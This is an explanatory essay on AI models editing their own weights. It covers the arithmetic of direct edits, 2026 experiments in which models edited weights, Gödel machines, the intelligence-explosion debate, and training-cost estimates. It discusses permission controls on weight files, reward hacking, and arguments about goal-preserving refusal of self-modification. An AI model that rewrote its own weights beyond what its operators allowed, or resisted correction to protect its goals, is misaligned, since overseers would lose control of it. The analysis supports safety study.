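# Why it is hard for a trained neural network to edit its own weights

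## What changing its own weights would require of a network

A neural network is a mathematical function that turns an input, such as text or an image, into an output using a very large set of adjustable numbers called weights. A long computation called training sets these numbers, and the developer normally leaves them alone afterwards. Language models, the networks behind chatbots, can now write software and reason about mathematics, so a model could in principle work out better values for its own weights and write them in. The idea dates back to at least 1947, when Alan Turing spoke of "letting the machine alter its own instructions", a remark that Fan, He and colleagues quote in *Language Models Can Rewrite Their Own Weights* (2026).

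In practice, it is difficult for a network to change its own weights because weights are hard to interpret, training is expensive, improvements are hard to verify, and most models have no access to the files that hold their weights. However, in November 2026 two research groups published cases in which a language model edited weights without any training, and in one case the model edited its own weights.

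### A network with six weights

The arithmetic is easiest to follow in a network far too small to be useful. This one takes in two numbers and gives out one. It has two layers, each of which multiplies what it receives by a matrix, a rectangular table of weights:

$$W_1=\begin{pmatrix}1 & -1\\ 0.5 & 1\end{pmatrix},\qquad W_2=\begin{pmatrix}2 & 0.5\end{pmatrix}$$

For the input (2, 1), the first row of $W_1$ gives 1×2 − 1×1 = 1, and the second gives 0.5×2 + 1×1 = 2. The network then replaces any negative number with zero. There are none here, but without that step the two layers would amount to a single matrix. The result, (1, 2), is the hidden state, the vector passed from one layer to the next. The second layer turns it into the output, 2×1 + 0.5×2 = 3. This whole computation is called a forward pass. It uses all six weights and changes none of them, so the same input gives 3 no matter how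 many times the network runs.

Now suppose that the right answer for (2, 1) is 4. Training needs a measure of error, and half the square of the gap will do: 0.5 in this case. For each weight, calculus gives a slope, the rate at which the error grows as that weight rises. The list of slopes is the gradient. Here it is −4, −2, −1 and −0.5 for the weights of $W_1$, read row by row, and −1 and −2 for those of $W_2$. An optimizer is the rule that converts slopes into new weights, and the simplest one subtracts a small multiple of each slope. With a multiple of 0.01 the weights become

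$$W_1=\begin{pmatrix}1.04 & -0.98\\ 0.51 & 1.005\end{pmatrix},\qquad W_2=\begin{pmatrix}2.01 & 0.52\end{pmatrix}$$

and the output for (2, 1) rises from 3 to about 3.26. Training repeats this step over an enormous number of examples. Fine-tuning is further training of an existing model, in which gradients computed from new examples or from rewards set the changes.

A person could change the weights without using calculus. Raising the last weight of the original network from 0.5 to 1 gives exactly 4, and so does raising the weight beside it from 2 to 3. Either would be a direct edit, a change worked out by reasoning or by formula and written in without a training run. The two edits work equally well for this input, but they have different effects on the input (1, 2), for which the hidden state is (0, 2.5) and the original output is 1.25. Suppose that this output was already right. The first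 edit doubles it to 2.5, while the second leaves it unchanged because the weight it changes multiplies a zero. The training step above also does some harm, moving the output to about 1.31. When a network loses earlier abilities in this way while learning something new, researchers call it catastrophic forgetting.

Many direct edits to large models are rank-one, meaning that the change to the matrix is a column vector times a row vector. Fan and colleagues gave their model a helper function that makes such an edit, replacing a matrix $W$ by $W-\alpha uu^{\top}W$. Here $u$ is a vector of length one that gives a direction in the hidden state, and the edit reduces the matrix's output along that direction by the fraction $\alpha$. With $u$ = (1, 0) and $\alpha$ = 0.05, the first row of the original $W_1$ shrinks from (1, −1) to (0.95, −0.95) and the second row does not change. In a matrix with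 thousands of rows and columns, such an edit may alter millions of entries, but the two vectors that describe it completely contain only thousands of numbers.

### From six weights to billions

A language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. It turns each token into a vector and passes the vectors through its layers, producing one hidden state per token at every layer. The largest model that Fan and colleagues studied, a version of Qwen3.5 with 27 billion weights, has 64 layers. Each layer adds to the hidden state through two output matrices, one in the attention block, which brings in information from earlier tokens, and one in the MLP, a small network much like the one above. After the last layer, the model scores every possible next token, the software around it picks one, and the network runs again on the lengthened text. *Speech and Language Processing* (Jurafsky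 and Martin, 2026) gives the full account.

The text of a conversation, known as the context, therefore grows while the weights stay fixed. A model can pick up a new task from a few examples in its context, but, as MIT News' *Teaching large language models how to absorb new knowledge* explains, that knowledge disappears before the next conversation. *Towards Self-Editing Models*, a post on the website of the MIT researcher Jyothish Pari, compares the weights to a program and the context to the tape on which the program writes, which can hold anything but cannot alter the program. The post's stated goal is a model that behaves like a Python script that modifies its own source file at the end of each run.

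Ordinary engineering adds a second separation, between the process that answers users (serving, or inference) and the one that computes gradients. *Weight Transfer*, part of the documentation for vLLM, a widely used program for serving models, describes how new weights travel from one to the other. The two sides open a channel once. For each update, the trainer then signals the serving side to prepare, sends the weights and closes the update. If a transfer fails midway, the serving model is left partly reloaded, but the server still passes its health check.

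The two processes can share a single chip, but at scale they usually run on different machines. *Native RL APIs in vLLM* (Hao, Hegde and colleagues, 2026) reports a run in which 16 machines served GLM-5.1 and another 16 trained it, with eight GPUs in each machine. A much smaller demonstration, vLLM's *rlhf async new apis*, puts the training model on one GPU and the serving engine on another. It pauses generation partway through a batch of answers, overwrites the old weights and resumes.

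### What a model would need

To improve itself by changing its weights, a model needs a way to find the weights worth changing, the computing power to change them, a test that distinguishes improvement from damage, and permission to save the new weights where the serving process will load them.

Finding the weights to change is easy when there are only six and the hidden state is very small. In a large model, one weight usually takes part in many unrelated computations, partly because networks pack more features into a hidden state than it has numbers, which researchers call superposition. Training avoids this difficulty because the gradient shows how the error changes with each weight, so it works even when nobody understands what the weights do. Editing weights directly, without a gradient, requires some idea of where the fault lies.

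A direct edit needs less computation and memory than a gradient update. Computing a gradient means keeping the intermediate results of the forward pass and working back through every layer, and the usual optimizers also store extra numbers for each weight. Fan and colleagues' sessions needed only forward passes, and the sessions that produced the largest gains each took a few hours on a single GPU. Testing could still be slow. In a session that allowed up to 16,384 tokens per answer, each test took so long that the model ran only a few and withdrew its edit. In a session capped at 4,096 tokens per answer, it ran many more tests and found an edit that they supported.

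The network would also need to verify its edits, which adds to the computation required. In the six-weight network, testing on the input (2, 1) could not distinguish the good edit from the bad one. That required an input that had not been used to choose the edit. Researchers call such test items held-out problems. They also prefer a paired test, in which the changed and unchanged models answer the same problems with the same random seeds (the numbers that fix the software's random choices among tokens), because otherwise a lucky draw can look like progress. Neither precaution helps if the measure is poor. A model may score well on it without doing what it was meant to capture, which is called reward hacking.

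Whether a network has permission to change its weights depends on whoever runs it. A model behind a company's website produces text, which doesn't in itself give it access to the file of weights. vLLM's web commands for replacing weights work only if the operator has switched on a developer mode. Anyone with a suitable computer can grant access to an open-weight model, which is one whose weights anyone can download, run and alter. Fan and colleagues gave such a model limited access. Their software let it replace most of its matrices but blocked changes to the input embedding (the table that turns tokens into vectors), the last normalisation and the output layer.

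Even then, the model does not normally rewrite the weights it is running on. In those experiments, the weights of the model doing the editing stayed constant throughout a session. The model edited a copy of itself, ran the copy on practice problems, and either submitted or withdrew the edit. If it submitted the edit, the edited copy then replaced the model in use. Each new session started from the original weights, so improvements to the editor did not build up across sessions. When people say a model edits itself, "itself" means the next version loaded. The swap can happen partway through an answer. Hao and colleagues describe a mode in which vLLM pauses unfinished answers while new weights arrive, so the model can begin a sentence with one set of weights and finish it with another.

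### Routes to a better model

Direct editing is only one way for a model to produce a better one. In the clearest example of it so far, one network edited another. In *Sparks of Weight-Space Programming*, Takehi, Teoh and colleagues (2026) asked OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra to make a small model, Qwen3.5-0.8B, better at mathematics without using gradients. Astra changed 0.016% of the weights, and the small model's score on the MATH-500 benchmark rose from 7.9% to 48.1%. The small model had been prone to repeating itself until it reached its length limit. Maier (2026) points out in *Weight-Space Programming* that the edit stopped this repetition but added no mathematical ability.

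A model can also write training data for itself and let an optimizer update the weights. *Self-Adapting Language Models* (Zweiger, Pari and colleagues, 2025) describes SEAL, a system in which a model rewrites new information as study material and may choose the settings for learning it. The paper calls each such text a "self-edit", but it is not a direct edit in the sense used above, because fine-tuning on the text is what changes the weights. Fine-tuning often leaves the original weights fixed and trains an adapter, a small set of added weights. LoRA is the best-known method for doing this.

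Other improvements don't change any weights. A model's scaffold is the prompts, code, memory and tools around it that turn its outputs into work. A model that writes itself a better search tool or better standing instructions becomes more useful as part of that system, though the network itself is unchanged. Anthropic keeps the weights behind each model name fixed, but warns in *Model IDs and versioning* that changes to its request router, safety classifiers and sampling logic can produce small differences in behaviour.

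Finally, a model can help train a successor, a separately trained model meant to replace it, for example by writing the training code, running the experiments or producing the data. Like an edited copy, a successor is a later version that someone must load. But an edited copy keeps nearly all of the old weights, and with them most of the old abilities and faults, whereas a successor gets its weights from its own training run, which is far more expensive than an edit.

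### What the evidence can show

Several kinds of evidence bear on these routes, and they don't all address the same question. A theorem about self-modifying machines holds for any system that satisfies its assumptions, but the hard part is determining whether a trained network does. Calculations of the resources a route needs can rule it out for a given budget, but they become outdated as chips and methods improve. Laboratory studies of how well people can read and edit weights measure what people can do with the tools available at the time, and a model using other methods might do better or worse.

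Experiments in which models change weights bear most directly on the question. A single success proves that something can happen but is little evidence of how often it does. Maier makes this point about the experiments with Astra, some of which rest on thousands of trials and others on three or four correct answers. In one, Astra had to identify which of two models had been made sycophantic, and it was right three times out of three, which guessing would achieve one time in eight. The repair of the looping model was evaluated on a great many test answers, but there was only one editing session at each budget of forward passes, so nobody knows how much the results of a second session would differ.

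Benchmarks of AI research measure how well models do on tasks that someone has turned into a scored test. Company reports cover the work of building successor models, which outsiders seldom see, but the company chooses what to count and publish. A written policy records what a developer intends to allow, but only testing the access controls can show whether a model could write to its weights anyway.

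## Theoretical arguments about machines that rewrite themselves

People theorised about self-improving machines decades before anyone could test the idea on a large neural network, and most of that theory is about a different kind of machine.

### From better machines to better source code

*Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (Good, 1965) defines an ultraintelligent machine as one that can far surpass all the intellectual activities of any person. Designing machines is one of those activities, so an ultraintelligent machine could design a better machine than people can, and that machine could design a better one still. Good called the result an "intelligence explosion". The argument requires a machine only to build a successor, not to alter itself. The premises also don't guarantee an explosion. If each improvement were half the size of the one before, the machines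 would keep improving forever, but their total gain would never exceed twice the first improvement.

Good also thought that people would have to understand more about the brain, or about thought, before they could design such a machine. Training a network has turned out to require much less understanding, so a very capable network may know no more than its makers about how its weights work.

The AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky coined the term "seed AI", which LessWrong's *Seed AI* defines as a general AI that improves itself by repeatedly rewriting its own source code without human help. In late 2008 he debated the idea with the economist Robin Hanson in a series of blog posts, later collected in *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (Hanson and Yudkowsky, 2013). One of his examples is an AI whose task is to write a better algorithm than X for storing and retrieving memories. This looks like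 any other programming task, except that the AI's own memory runs on X, so the AI can install the new algorithm in itself and start the next task with a better memory.

Yudkowsky compared this to reinvesting the interest on a bond. If the owner spends the interest each year, the total received grows linearly, $y=mt$. If the owner buys more bonds with it, the total grows in proportion to its current size, $dy/dt=my$, which makes the growth exponential. He didn't think such an equation could describe a real self-improving AI, which he expected either to stall almost at once or to run away. An optimising compiler, a program that makes other programs faster, stalls because it can rewrite itself for a speed gain of perhaps 50%, but only once. Eurisko, an early AI program that modified its own rules of thumb, made a few useful changes and then stopped improving. He compared the runaway case to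 a nuclear chain reaction. If each neutron leads to 1.0006 new ones, 1,000 neutrons become about 400,000 after 10,000 generations, whereas at 0.9994 only two or three are left.

Hanson agreed that improvements feed on one another, but he doubted that a single project could use this to get far ahead of everyone else. His test case was Douglas Engelbart's team, which set out in the 1960s to build computer tools that would help it build better tools. In 1968 the team demonstrated the mouse, hypertext and video conferencing. A few years later it had lost most of its funding, and its tools had not made it radically productive even at improving tools. Hanson thought this was because good tools depend on thousands of small insights from many builders and users. In a later post he compared minds to cities, whose parts depend on each other so intricately that nobody knows enough to redesign the whole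 at once.

Yudkowsky answered that natural selection had reached the human brain by blind search without running into diminishing returns, and that the brain still had plenty of visible flaws to correct. Hanson replied that he could tell a car's bumper was too heavy without having any idea how to make a car. His reply applies well to weights, because noticing that a model makes a certain mistake is much easier than finding the weights responsible. But neither man had trained networks in mind. Yudkowsky emphatically rejected neural networks at the time, because he thought people who did not understand how their AI worked could not predict what it would do.

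### The Gödel machine

A program that rewrites itself also needs some way to tell a good rewrite from a bad one. In *Gödel Machines*, Schmidhuber (2003) proposed a strict rule under which the machine rewrites itself only after proving that the rewrite is beneficial. The machine is named after the logician Kurt Gödel, who constructed mathematical formulas that refer to themselves.

The design begins with a utility function, a formula for what the machine should maximise. Schmidhuber's main example is the total reward that the machine can expect over the rest of its life:

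$$u(s,Env)=E_\mu\left[\sum_{\tau=time}^{T} r(\tau)\;\middle|\;s,Env\right]$$

Here $r(\tau)$ is the reward at step $\tau$, $T$ is the last step of the machine's life, $s$ is the machine's current state (including its software), and $Env$ is the state of its environment. $E_\mu$ averages over the ways the environment might behave.

The initial software has two parts. One does the machine's ordinary job, perhaps badly, and the other searches for proofs, starting from axioms that describe the hardware, the rewards and costs, the environment, the utility function and the software itself. The software can contain its own description without circularity, just as a program can print its own text.

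The proof searcher tries out short programs that write proofs, and it allots more running time to the shorter ones. Along with each proof it prepares a candidate rewrite, and it looks for a proof of one particular statement:

$$u(\text{switch to the rewrite now})>u(\text{keep the present software and go on searching})$$

When a Gödel machine proves that a rewrite is worth more than keeping its current code and continuing to search, it runs the rewrite, which may replace any of its software, including the proof searcher. The value of continuing to search already includes any better rewrite the searcher might find later, so the proof also shows that waiting for something better is not worthwhile. Schmidhuber therefore calls the switch globally optimal. The result assumes that the machine's axioms are consistent, and it depends on how accurately they describe the world.

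The machine cannot replace the proof with a complete trial of a rewrite, because the utility function covers the rest of the machine's life and the trial would last just as long. An earlier algorithm of Schmidhuber's relied on partial evidence, periodically undoing any self-modification that had not led to faster reward.

Nobody has built a full Gödel machine, because proving that a rewrite will help is so hard. Gödel showed that any consistent formal system that includes arithmetic leaves some true statements unprovable, so the machine must ignore some rewrites that would help. Schmidhuber replies that people can't do much either when no proof of a rewrite's usefulness exists, but engineers routinely adopt changes based on tests.

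The time the search takes is a more practical obstacle. Schmidhuber proves that the search takes at most a constant factor longer than the best proof-writing program, but the constant can be huge. If there are ten possible instructions, all treated as equally likely, the constant for a proof-writing program 20 instructions long is $10^{20}$. Machines have become far better at proving theorems since 2003, so a modern prover could replace this blind search.

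A Gödel machine would still need axioms about the world, and these are the hardest thing to supply. In Schmidhuber's example of an easy proof, a rewrite doubles the speed of one of the proof searcher's subroutines without changing its results, so the proof needs very few assumptions about the environment. To prove that a rewrite makes a chatbot more helpful, someone would have to state formally what users will ask and which answers are good. The Darwin Gödel Machine, a later system that rewrites the software around a language model, uses tests instead of proofs.

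### When the program is a matrix of numbers

A network's weights are exact numbers and its forward pass is plain arithmetic, so a Gödel machine could state both as axioms and prove facts about an edit. In the six-weight network, the first hidden number is $x_1-x_2$ when that is positive and zero otherwise. Raising the first weight of $W_2$ from 2 to 3 therefore adds $x_1-x_2$ to the output when $x_1>x_2$ and changes nothing for any other input. This proof covers every possible input, but it doesn't show whether the edit is an improvement. That depends on which inputs will arrive and what the right answers to them are, and the weights don't contain that information.

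In a larger network, even the first half of this becomes difficult. The network either sets each hidden number to zero or lets it through, so two hidden numbers give four cases and a thousand give up to $2^{1000}$.

Source code is also organized in ways that make it easier to edit than weights. Yudkowsky's AI can find algorithm X because somebody wrote it as a separate piece, named it, perhaps added a comment, and let the rest of the program use it only through a few defined commands. The AI can test a replacement separately before installing it. Training a network adjusts all its weights together to reduce the error, without requiring memory and grammar to use separate weights.

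A network includes some ordinary source code, the fairly short program that multiplies the matrices, and a model could rewrite it as a programmer would. This might make the program faster, and a Gödel machine might be able to prove that sort of gain. But like the compiler's gains, these soon run out, and they don't change what the network has learned.

A weight matrix thus resembles Hanson's city more than Yudkowsky's program. Unlike the city, however, the matrix can be redesigned all at once through training, so Hanson's objection applies only to an editor that works without gradients.

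### Networks built to change their own weights

Some networks are designed to rewrite their own weights as they run. *A 'Self-Referential' Weight Matrix* (Schmidhuber, 1993) describes a network that receives its own errors as input and can read and modify any of its weights, including those that control the modifying. Each weight has a binary address, so 20 digits are enough to address a million weights. Schmidhuber aimed to show that such a network is possible, and he acknowledged that it needs a great deal of computation at every step.

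Irie, Schlag and colleagues (2022), in *A Modern Self-Referential Weight Matrix That Learns to Modify Itself*, replaced these single-weight changes with rank-one edits. At each step, their matrix $W$ turns the input into an output, two vectors $k$ and $q$, and a number $\beta$ that sets the size of the change. The network feeds $k$ and $q$ back through the same matrix, which gives the responses $\bar v$ and $v$, and then changes the matrix:

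$$W_t=W_{t-1}+\sigma(\beta_t)\,(v_t-\bar v_t)\otimes\phi(k_t)$$

The function $\sigma$ keeps the size between 0 and 1, $\phi$ turns a vector into positive numbers that add up to 1, and $\otimes$ multiplies a column by a row. The edit moves the matrix's response to $k$ part of the way towards its response to $q$. This forward pass changes the weights, unlike that of an ordinary language model.

Irie and colleagues tested the design in an agent that learned six video games, using a network with about 970,000 trainable weights. On levels it had not trained on, the agent scored 20.0 on a normalised scale, against 15.3 for the same network without self-modification. When they trained and tested a version that wiped its weight changes at fixed intervals instead of at the end of each game, it scored only 16.1, so the accumulated changes helped the agent score higher.

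It is less clear how much the network gained from being able to change *all* its weights. DeltaNet, an earlier design in which one fixed matrix rewrites another, scored 18.6, and the scores of both designs varied by nearly two points between runs and sets of levels. The self-modifying network had a somewhat larger lead in an image-recognition task that switched partway from handwritten characters to photographs. It classified 53.3% of the photographs correctly, compared with 50.4% for DeltaNet.

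The network learned to edit its weights well through ordinary training. Over 300 million steps of play, gradient updates adjusted its starting weights so that the changes it then made to them would raise the reward. A language model normally has no output that writes to its weights, so its training has never rewarded it for editing them well. Someone could add such an output to a finished model, but this would not teach the model to use it. The model's knowledge of editing weights has to come from elsewhere, such as the texts on neural networks in its training data and its general ability to reason and write code. The game-playing network also lost its changes at the end of each game and began the next from the same starting weights, so the changes were temporary adjustments to the task, much like a language model's context.

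### Whether a system would want to change itself

Irie and colleagues warn that nothing guarantees that a network's changes to itself will preserve the objective it was trained for. A sufficiently capable system might notice this danger and decline to edit itself. According to an old wiki entry on the Alignment Forum, a site for AI safety research, a system that foresees that a modification would change its goal will judge the modification by its current goal, and so will reject it. A system whose goal is to prove theorems, for example, has reason to refuse an edit that would give it a different goal, because it would then prove fewer theorems. The Gödel machine follows the same principle, since it can replace its utility function only after proving that the replacement is better according to the old one. A network that cannot read its own weights cannot check how an edit would affect its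 goals, so by this argument it should not edit those weights.

Yudkowsky thought that, by default, an AI built without deep understanding would improve itself haphazardly and let its values drift until it became capable enough to guarantee that later changes would preserve them. Such an AI might not notice the drift, or it might accept the risk. Suppose it values its present prospects at 100, its prospects after a successful edit at 120, and its prospects after an edit that corrupts its goal at 0. If it maximises expected value, it should make the edit whenever the chance of corruption is below one in six.

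Small risks add up over many changes, however. Yudkowsky wanted a guarantee that would hold through a billion successive self-modifications. If each one had a one-in-a-billion chance of corrupting the system's goal, the goal would survive all of them only about 37% of the time. This is a good reason for a cautious system to require proof that a change preserves its goal, but it does not show that real systems will be cautious.

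The argument also assumes that the system has a settled goal and acts to protect it. Whether language models have such a goal is an empirical question. The model in Fan and colleagues' experiments did edit copies of itself when they gave it the task. A successor might also end up with quite different goals, so a system that refused to edit itself on these grounds would have at least as much reason to refuse to help train a successor.

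### Possibility and pace

Self-reference doesn't prevent a machine from rewriting itself, since a program can contain a complete description of itself and act on it, and a network can change every one of its weights. The impossibility theorems don't rule out self-improvement either. Gödel's theorem limits what a machine can prove about its changes, but a machine that relies on tests can adopt changes it can't prove are improvements.

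Theory is much less informative about how much each improvement would help with the next. Yudkowsky returned to this question in a 2013 technical report, *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, and titled its last section "An Open Problem". The speed of self-improvement also depends on how long each round takes, so some later models of it include retraining time. If each round multiplied a system's abilities by 1.5 but required a six-month training run, those abilities would grow 2.25-fold in a year. If each round took a week, they would grow more than a billionfold.

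## Calculations of what training and retraining cost

A few rules of thumb give a fair estimate of how much each round of self-improvement costs and how long it takes.

### Operations and memory

In a forward pass, the network multiplies each weight by a number and adds the product to a running total. A language model repeats these two operations for every token it reads or writes, so a model with $N$ weights needs about $2N$ operations per token, or 54 billion for a model with 27 billion weights. Attention adds some more operations, mainly when the text is very long.

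Training needs about $6N$, because each weight takes part twice more in the backward pass that computes the gradient. The six-weight network shows both uses. Its last weight, 0.5, multiplied the hidden number 2, and the error changes at a rate of −1 as the output rises. Multiplying −1 by 2 gives that weight's slope, −2. Multiplying −1 by the weight itself gives −0.5, the rate at which the error changes with the hidden number, and the layer below needs this to work out its own slopes. In a large network, each use costs a multiplication and an addition, so the backward pass adds $4N$ operations to the $2N$ of the forward pass. Training on $D$ tokens takes

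$$C\approx 6ND$$

operations in all.

The memory needed to run a model is about 2 bytes per weight at 16-bit precision. For 27 billion weights that is 54 GB, which fits on one 80 GB GPU such as Nvidia's H100. Training needs far more, because the usual optimizer, Adam, keeps two running averages for every weight, one of its slope and one of the slope's square. In mixed-precision training, the network does most of its arithmetic with 16-bit numbers, but the optimizer also keeps a 32-bit copy of each weight so that rounding doesn't wipe out very small changes. The total per weight is

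$$\underbrace{2}_{\text{weight}}+\underbrace{2}_{\text{slope}}+\underbrace{4}_{\text{32-bit copy}}+\underbrace{4+4}_{\text{Adam's averages}}=16\ \text{bytes}$$

or 432 GB for the whole model, which would nearly fill six such GPUs. The backward pass also needs the activations, the intermediate results of the forward pass, and these take up more memory as the texts get longer. Software can discard most of them and compute them again when needed, but that costs up to one more forward pass.

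In a mixture-of-experts model, each token uses only a fraction of the weights. The amount of computation depends on the number of weights used, but the memory required depends on the total number.

Writing a direct edit into the weights takes very little computation by comparison. A rank-one edit to a matrix with 5,000 rows and 5,000 columns takes about 100 million operations, less than 1/500 of what the 27-billion-weight model uses on a single token. Nearly all the work is in finding and testing the edit.

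### From an adapter to a new model

For each weight matrix $W$, LoRA's adapter consists of two thin matrices, whose product the network adds to $W$:

$$W'=W+BA$$

If $W$ has 5,000 rows and 5,000 columns, it contains 25 million weights. If $B$ has 16 columns and $A$ has 16 rows, the adapter contains only 160,000. An adapter with one column and one row has the same form as a rank-one edit, but gradient descent sets its two vectors.

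If the adapters for a 27-billion-weight model contain 1% as many weights as the model, training takes about 58 GB before activations instead of 432 GB, because only the adapter weights need the full 16 bytes each. Computation falls by a smaller proportion, from $6N$ to about $4N$ operations per token. Training no longer computes slopes for the original weights, but it still has to pass the error back through them to earlier layers.

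The table below shows the estimated cost of four ways of training such a model, assuming each GPU sustains 400 trillion operations per second, roughly 40% of an H100's peak, and rents for $3 an hour.

| Route | Tokens | Memory before activations | GPU-hours | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adapter | 10 million | 58 GB | 0.75 | $2 |
| Full fine-tuning | 10 million | 432 GB | 1.1 | $3 |
| Reinforcement learning | 164 billion | 486 GB | 25,000 | $74,000 |
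| New pretraining run | 15 trillion | 432 GB | 1.7 million | $5 million |

With so few tokens, the price difference is trivial, so the adapter's advantage is that it can run on one GPU. A system such as SEAL, which fine-tunes a model repeatedly, benefits from this at every update.

Reinforcement learning takes more computation because the model has to generate its own training data. It makes many attempts at each problem, a program scores them, and gradient updates make the higher-scoring attempts more likely. The table assumes 1,000 updates, each using 256 problems, with 64 attempts per problem and 10,000 tokens per attempt. Each token takes about $2N$ operations to generate and $6N$ to train on. The memory figure includes a second copy of the weights for generating the attempts.

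Even so, the table probably understates the cost of writing. A model writes one token at a time, and the GPU must read all 54 GB of weights from memory for each token. On an H100 the reading takes about 16 milliseconds and the arithmetic only 0.14, so writing is efficient only if the GPU works on a hundred or more answers at once. Even then, unless the developer spreads each copy of the model over several GPUs, a 10,000-token attempt takes at least 2.7 minutes, and 1,000 updates in sequence take about 45 hours.

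Hao and colleagues describe a GLM-5.1 run on 256 GPUs, which would cost about $18,000 a day at $3 an hour per GPU. Microsoft AI (2026) trained its reasoning model MAI-Thinking-1 from scratch and then ran reinforcement learning for many thousands of steps, compared with the thousand in the table.

The pretraining estimate can be checked against a published price. *>10x More Efficient Pretraining* (2026), from the AI company Magic, prices a run with about half of GPT-3's computation at roughly $0.5 million on Nvidia's GB200 chips. GPT-3 had 175 billion weights and trained on 300 billion tokens, so half its computation is about $1.6\times10^{23}$ operations, which would cost $330,000 at the table's rates.

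The company matched DeepSeek V4 Pro Base, a leading open-weight model, with about one-fiftieth of the computation. It then used ten times as much computation to train another model for about $4 million, and estimated that a model this capable would otherwise cost more than $100 million. The cost of pretraining a model of a given quality can thus differ more than twentyfold between training recipes. These figures exclude failed runs, earlier experiments and salaries.

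Money doesn't buy unlimited speed either. The pretraining run in the table would take 70 days on 1,000 GPUs. It would take a week on 10,000 if the work divided perfectly, which it rarely does. The largest runs currently last three months or more, according to Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026), in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*

### Why some improvements need a fresh run

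Trained weights suit the program that surrounded them during training, and they can be wrong for a redesigned one. Suppose someone redesigns the six-weight network so that it removes the minus sign from a negative hidden number instead of replacing the number with zero. The output for (2, 1) is still 3. But for (1, 2), the hidden state changes from (0, 2.5) to (1, 2.5), and the output rises from 1.25 to 3.25, even though the weights are the same.

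A little more training would repair a network this small. In a language model, changing how tokens are combined, or how text is divided into tokens, can disrupt billions of weights, and it is often better to start again from random values. Some changes in architecture are less disruptive. For example, adding a third hidden number to the small network with an outgoing weight of zero leaves the output unchanged, and further training can then adjust the weights to use the new number.

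Better training data also helps most when a run uses it from the beginning. In *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, Patel and Han (2026) trained small models on every combination of public training recipes and public text collections from different years between 2019 and 2025. At the largest scale they tried, the newer data reduced the computation needed for a given benchmark score by a factor of 12.0, and the newer model designs reduced it by a factor of 3.7. If the two gains multiply, the combined reduction is a factor of about 44. Adjusting a few weights in a finished model cannot produce gains like these. Patel and Han add that the newer designs mattered most because they made much larger training runs possible.

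Other improvements don't require a new training run. Forethought's *Will the Need to Retrain AI Models from Scratch* (2025) lists better prompts, better tool use, quantization (storing weights with fewer bits) and perhaps fine-tuning. A model that finds one of these improvements can benefit from it almost immediately.

### Whether retraining would stop progress from accelerating

Forethought, a research organisation, considered a version of Good's feedback loop in which AI systems do all the research needed to improve AI software. Economists' models of research suggest that this loop could accelerate without new hardware, an outcome Forethought calls a software intelligence explosion. But if each generation of AI takes months to train, the loop might not accelerate.

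Forethought's first calculation starts from its median estimate that software efficiency must double about five times before the pace of software progress doubles. For the whole cycle to run twice as fast, training must also take half as long. The developer can achieve this by using one more doubling of efficiency to train an equally capable model with half the computation, instead of training a better one. The pace of the cycle then doubles after six doublings of efficiency instead of five, so acceleration takes about 20% longer but does not stop.

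Retraining slows the fastest scenarios most. In a more extreme scenario, where one doubling of efficiency would otherwise double the pace, it takes two doublings with retraining.

This calculation assumes that developers steadily shorten their training runs as progress speeds up, but a second one, in a spreadsheet, assumes they don't. In the second, full automation arrives suddenly, when software is already improving about ten times as fast as today but the first fully capable model has just taken 100 days to train. Half the computing power then goes to research and half to training. The table gives the number of months until the equations reach infinity, a point no real system would reach because something else would limit it first.

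| Software doublings needed to double the pace | No retraining | First run of 100 days | First run of 30 days |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4.3 | 8 | 27 | 16 |
| 3 | 5 | 16 | 10 |
| 1.5 | 1.3 | 4.6 | 3.2 |

If each training run takes 100 days, retraining makes the process take about three times as long, and Forethought concludes that it would probably last more than ten months. It could take less time than that if runs were shorter or if large gains were possible without retraining.

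The spreadsheet is based on the generous assumption that its model trains continuously, adding each day's computation to all earlier computation and using the best algorithm available that day. A run that starts from scratch loses the earlier training and has to keep roughly the same recipe until it ends, so it always falls behind this ideal. The spreadsheet is therefore a better answer to the objection about time than to the objection about architecture. Forethought describes the work as a rough research note and has limited confidence in its methods.

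The same conflict appears in Chan and colleagues' projection. They calculate that full automation could raise the pace of progress tenfold in about a year and a half. At that pace, a year's worth of progress at today's rate would take about five weeks. A three-month run would span two and a half years' worth, and its recipe would be obsolete long before it finished. The projection therefore depends on shorter runs or on improving the same model repeatedly after pretraining. Chan and colleagues mention both as workarounds but say there is no direct evidence of how far either could go.

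### Whether experiments are the tighter limit

Researchers also use computing power to test ideas. A million automated researchers might produce a million ideas, but if testing each one took a large training run, most would wait in a queue.

Economists describe this with a production function, a formula for how much research comes out of given amounts of computing power $K$ and labour $L$:

$$F=\left(\gamma K^{\frac{\sigma-1}{\sigma}}+(1-\gamma)L^{\frac{\sigma-1}{\sigma}}\right)^{\frac{\sigma}{\sigma-1}}$$

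Here $\gamma$ is the weight given to computing power, and $\sigma$, the elasticity of substitution, measures how easily one input can replace the other. With $\gamma$ at one half, one unit of each input produces one unit of research. From there, a hundredfold increase in labour raises research about thirtyfold if $\sigma$ is 2, but even infinite labour only doubles it if $\sigma$ is 0.5.

Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, estimated $\sigma$ from the behaviour of OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024, when computing power became much cheaper relative to researchers' wages. If the firms responded by buying much more computing power per employee, then computing power and researchers are probably good substitutes. On this reading, Whitfill and Wu found a $\sigma$ of 2.58, which would allow an intelligence explosion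 if good ideas don't become harder to find too quickly.

A second estimate used the same data but assumed that raw computing power matters less than the number of experiments a firm can run at close to the size of its best model. Those experiments become more expensive as the models grow, and more efficient algorithms don't increase their number, because the firm also uses those algorithms to train a bigger model. The resulting $\sigma$ was −0.10. The economic model doesn't allow negative values, but the estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero, at which extra researchers contribute nothing without extra experiments.

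The data can't show which assumption is right. There are only 27 observations, each covering one firm in one year. Whitfill and Wu also had no direct figures for most firms' research computing, so they set it at one third of training computing in every observation, based on a news report about OpenAI in 2024. This fixed ratio makes the number of near-frontier experiments constant, and Whitfill and Wu warn that this could make the second estimate badly wrong.

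People who expect compute to be a bottleneck think that ideas eventually need testing at full scale. The research group Epoch AI has also pointed out that in other parts of the economy, it is often hard to substitute one input for another. Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* quotes this argument and disputes it. People who doubt the bottleneck expect better researchers to choose experiments more carefully and learn more from small ones.

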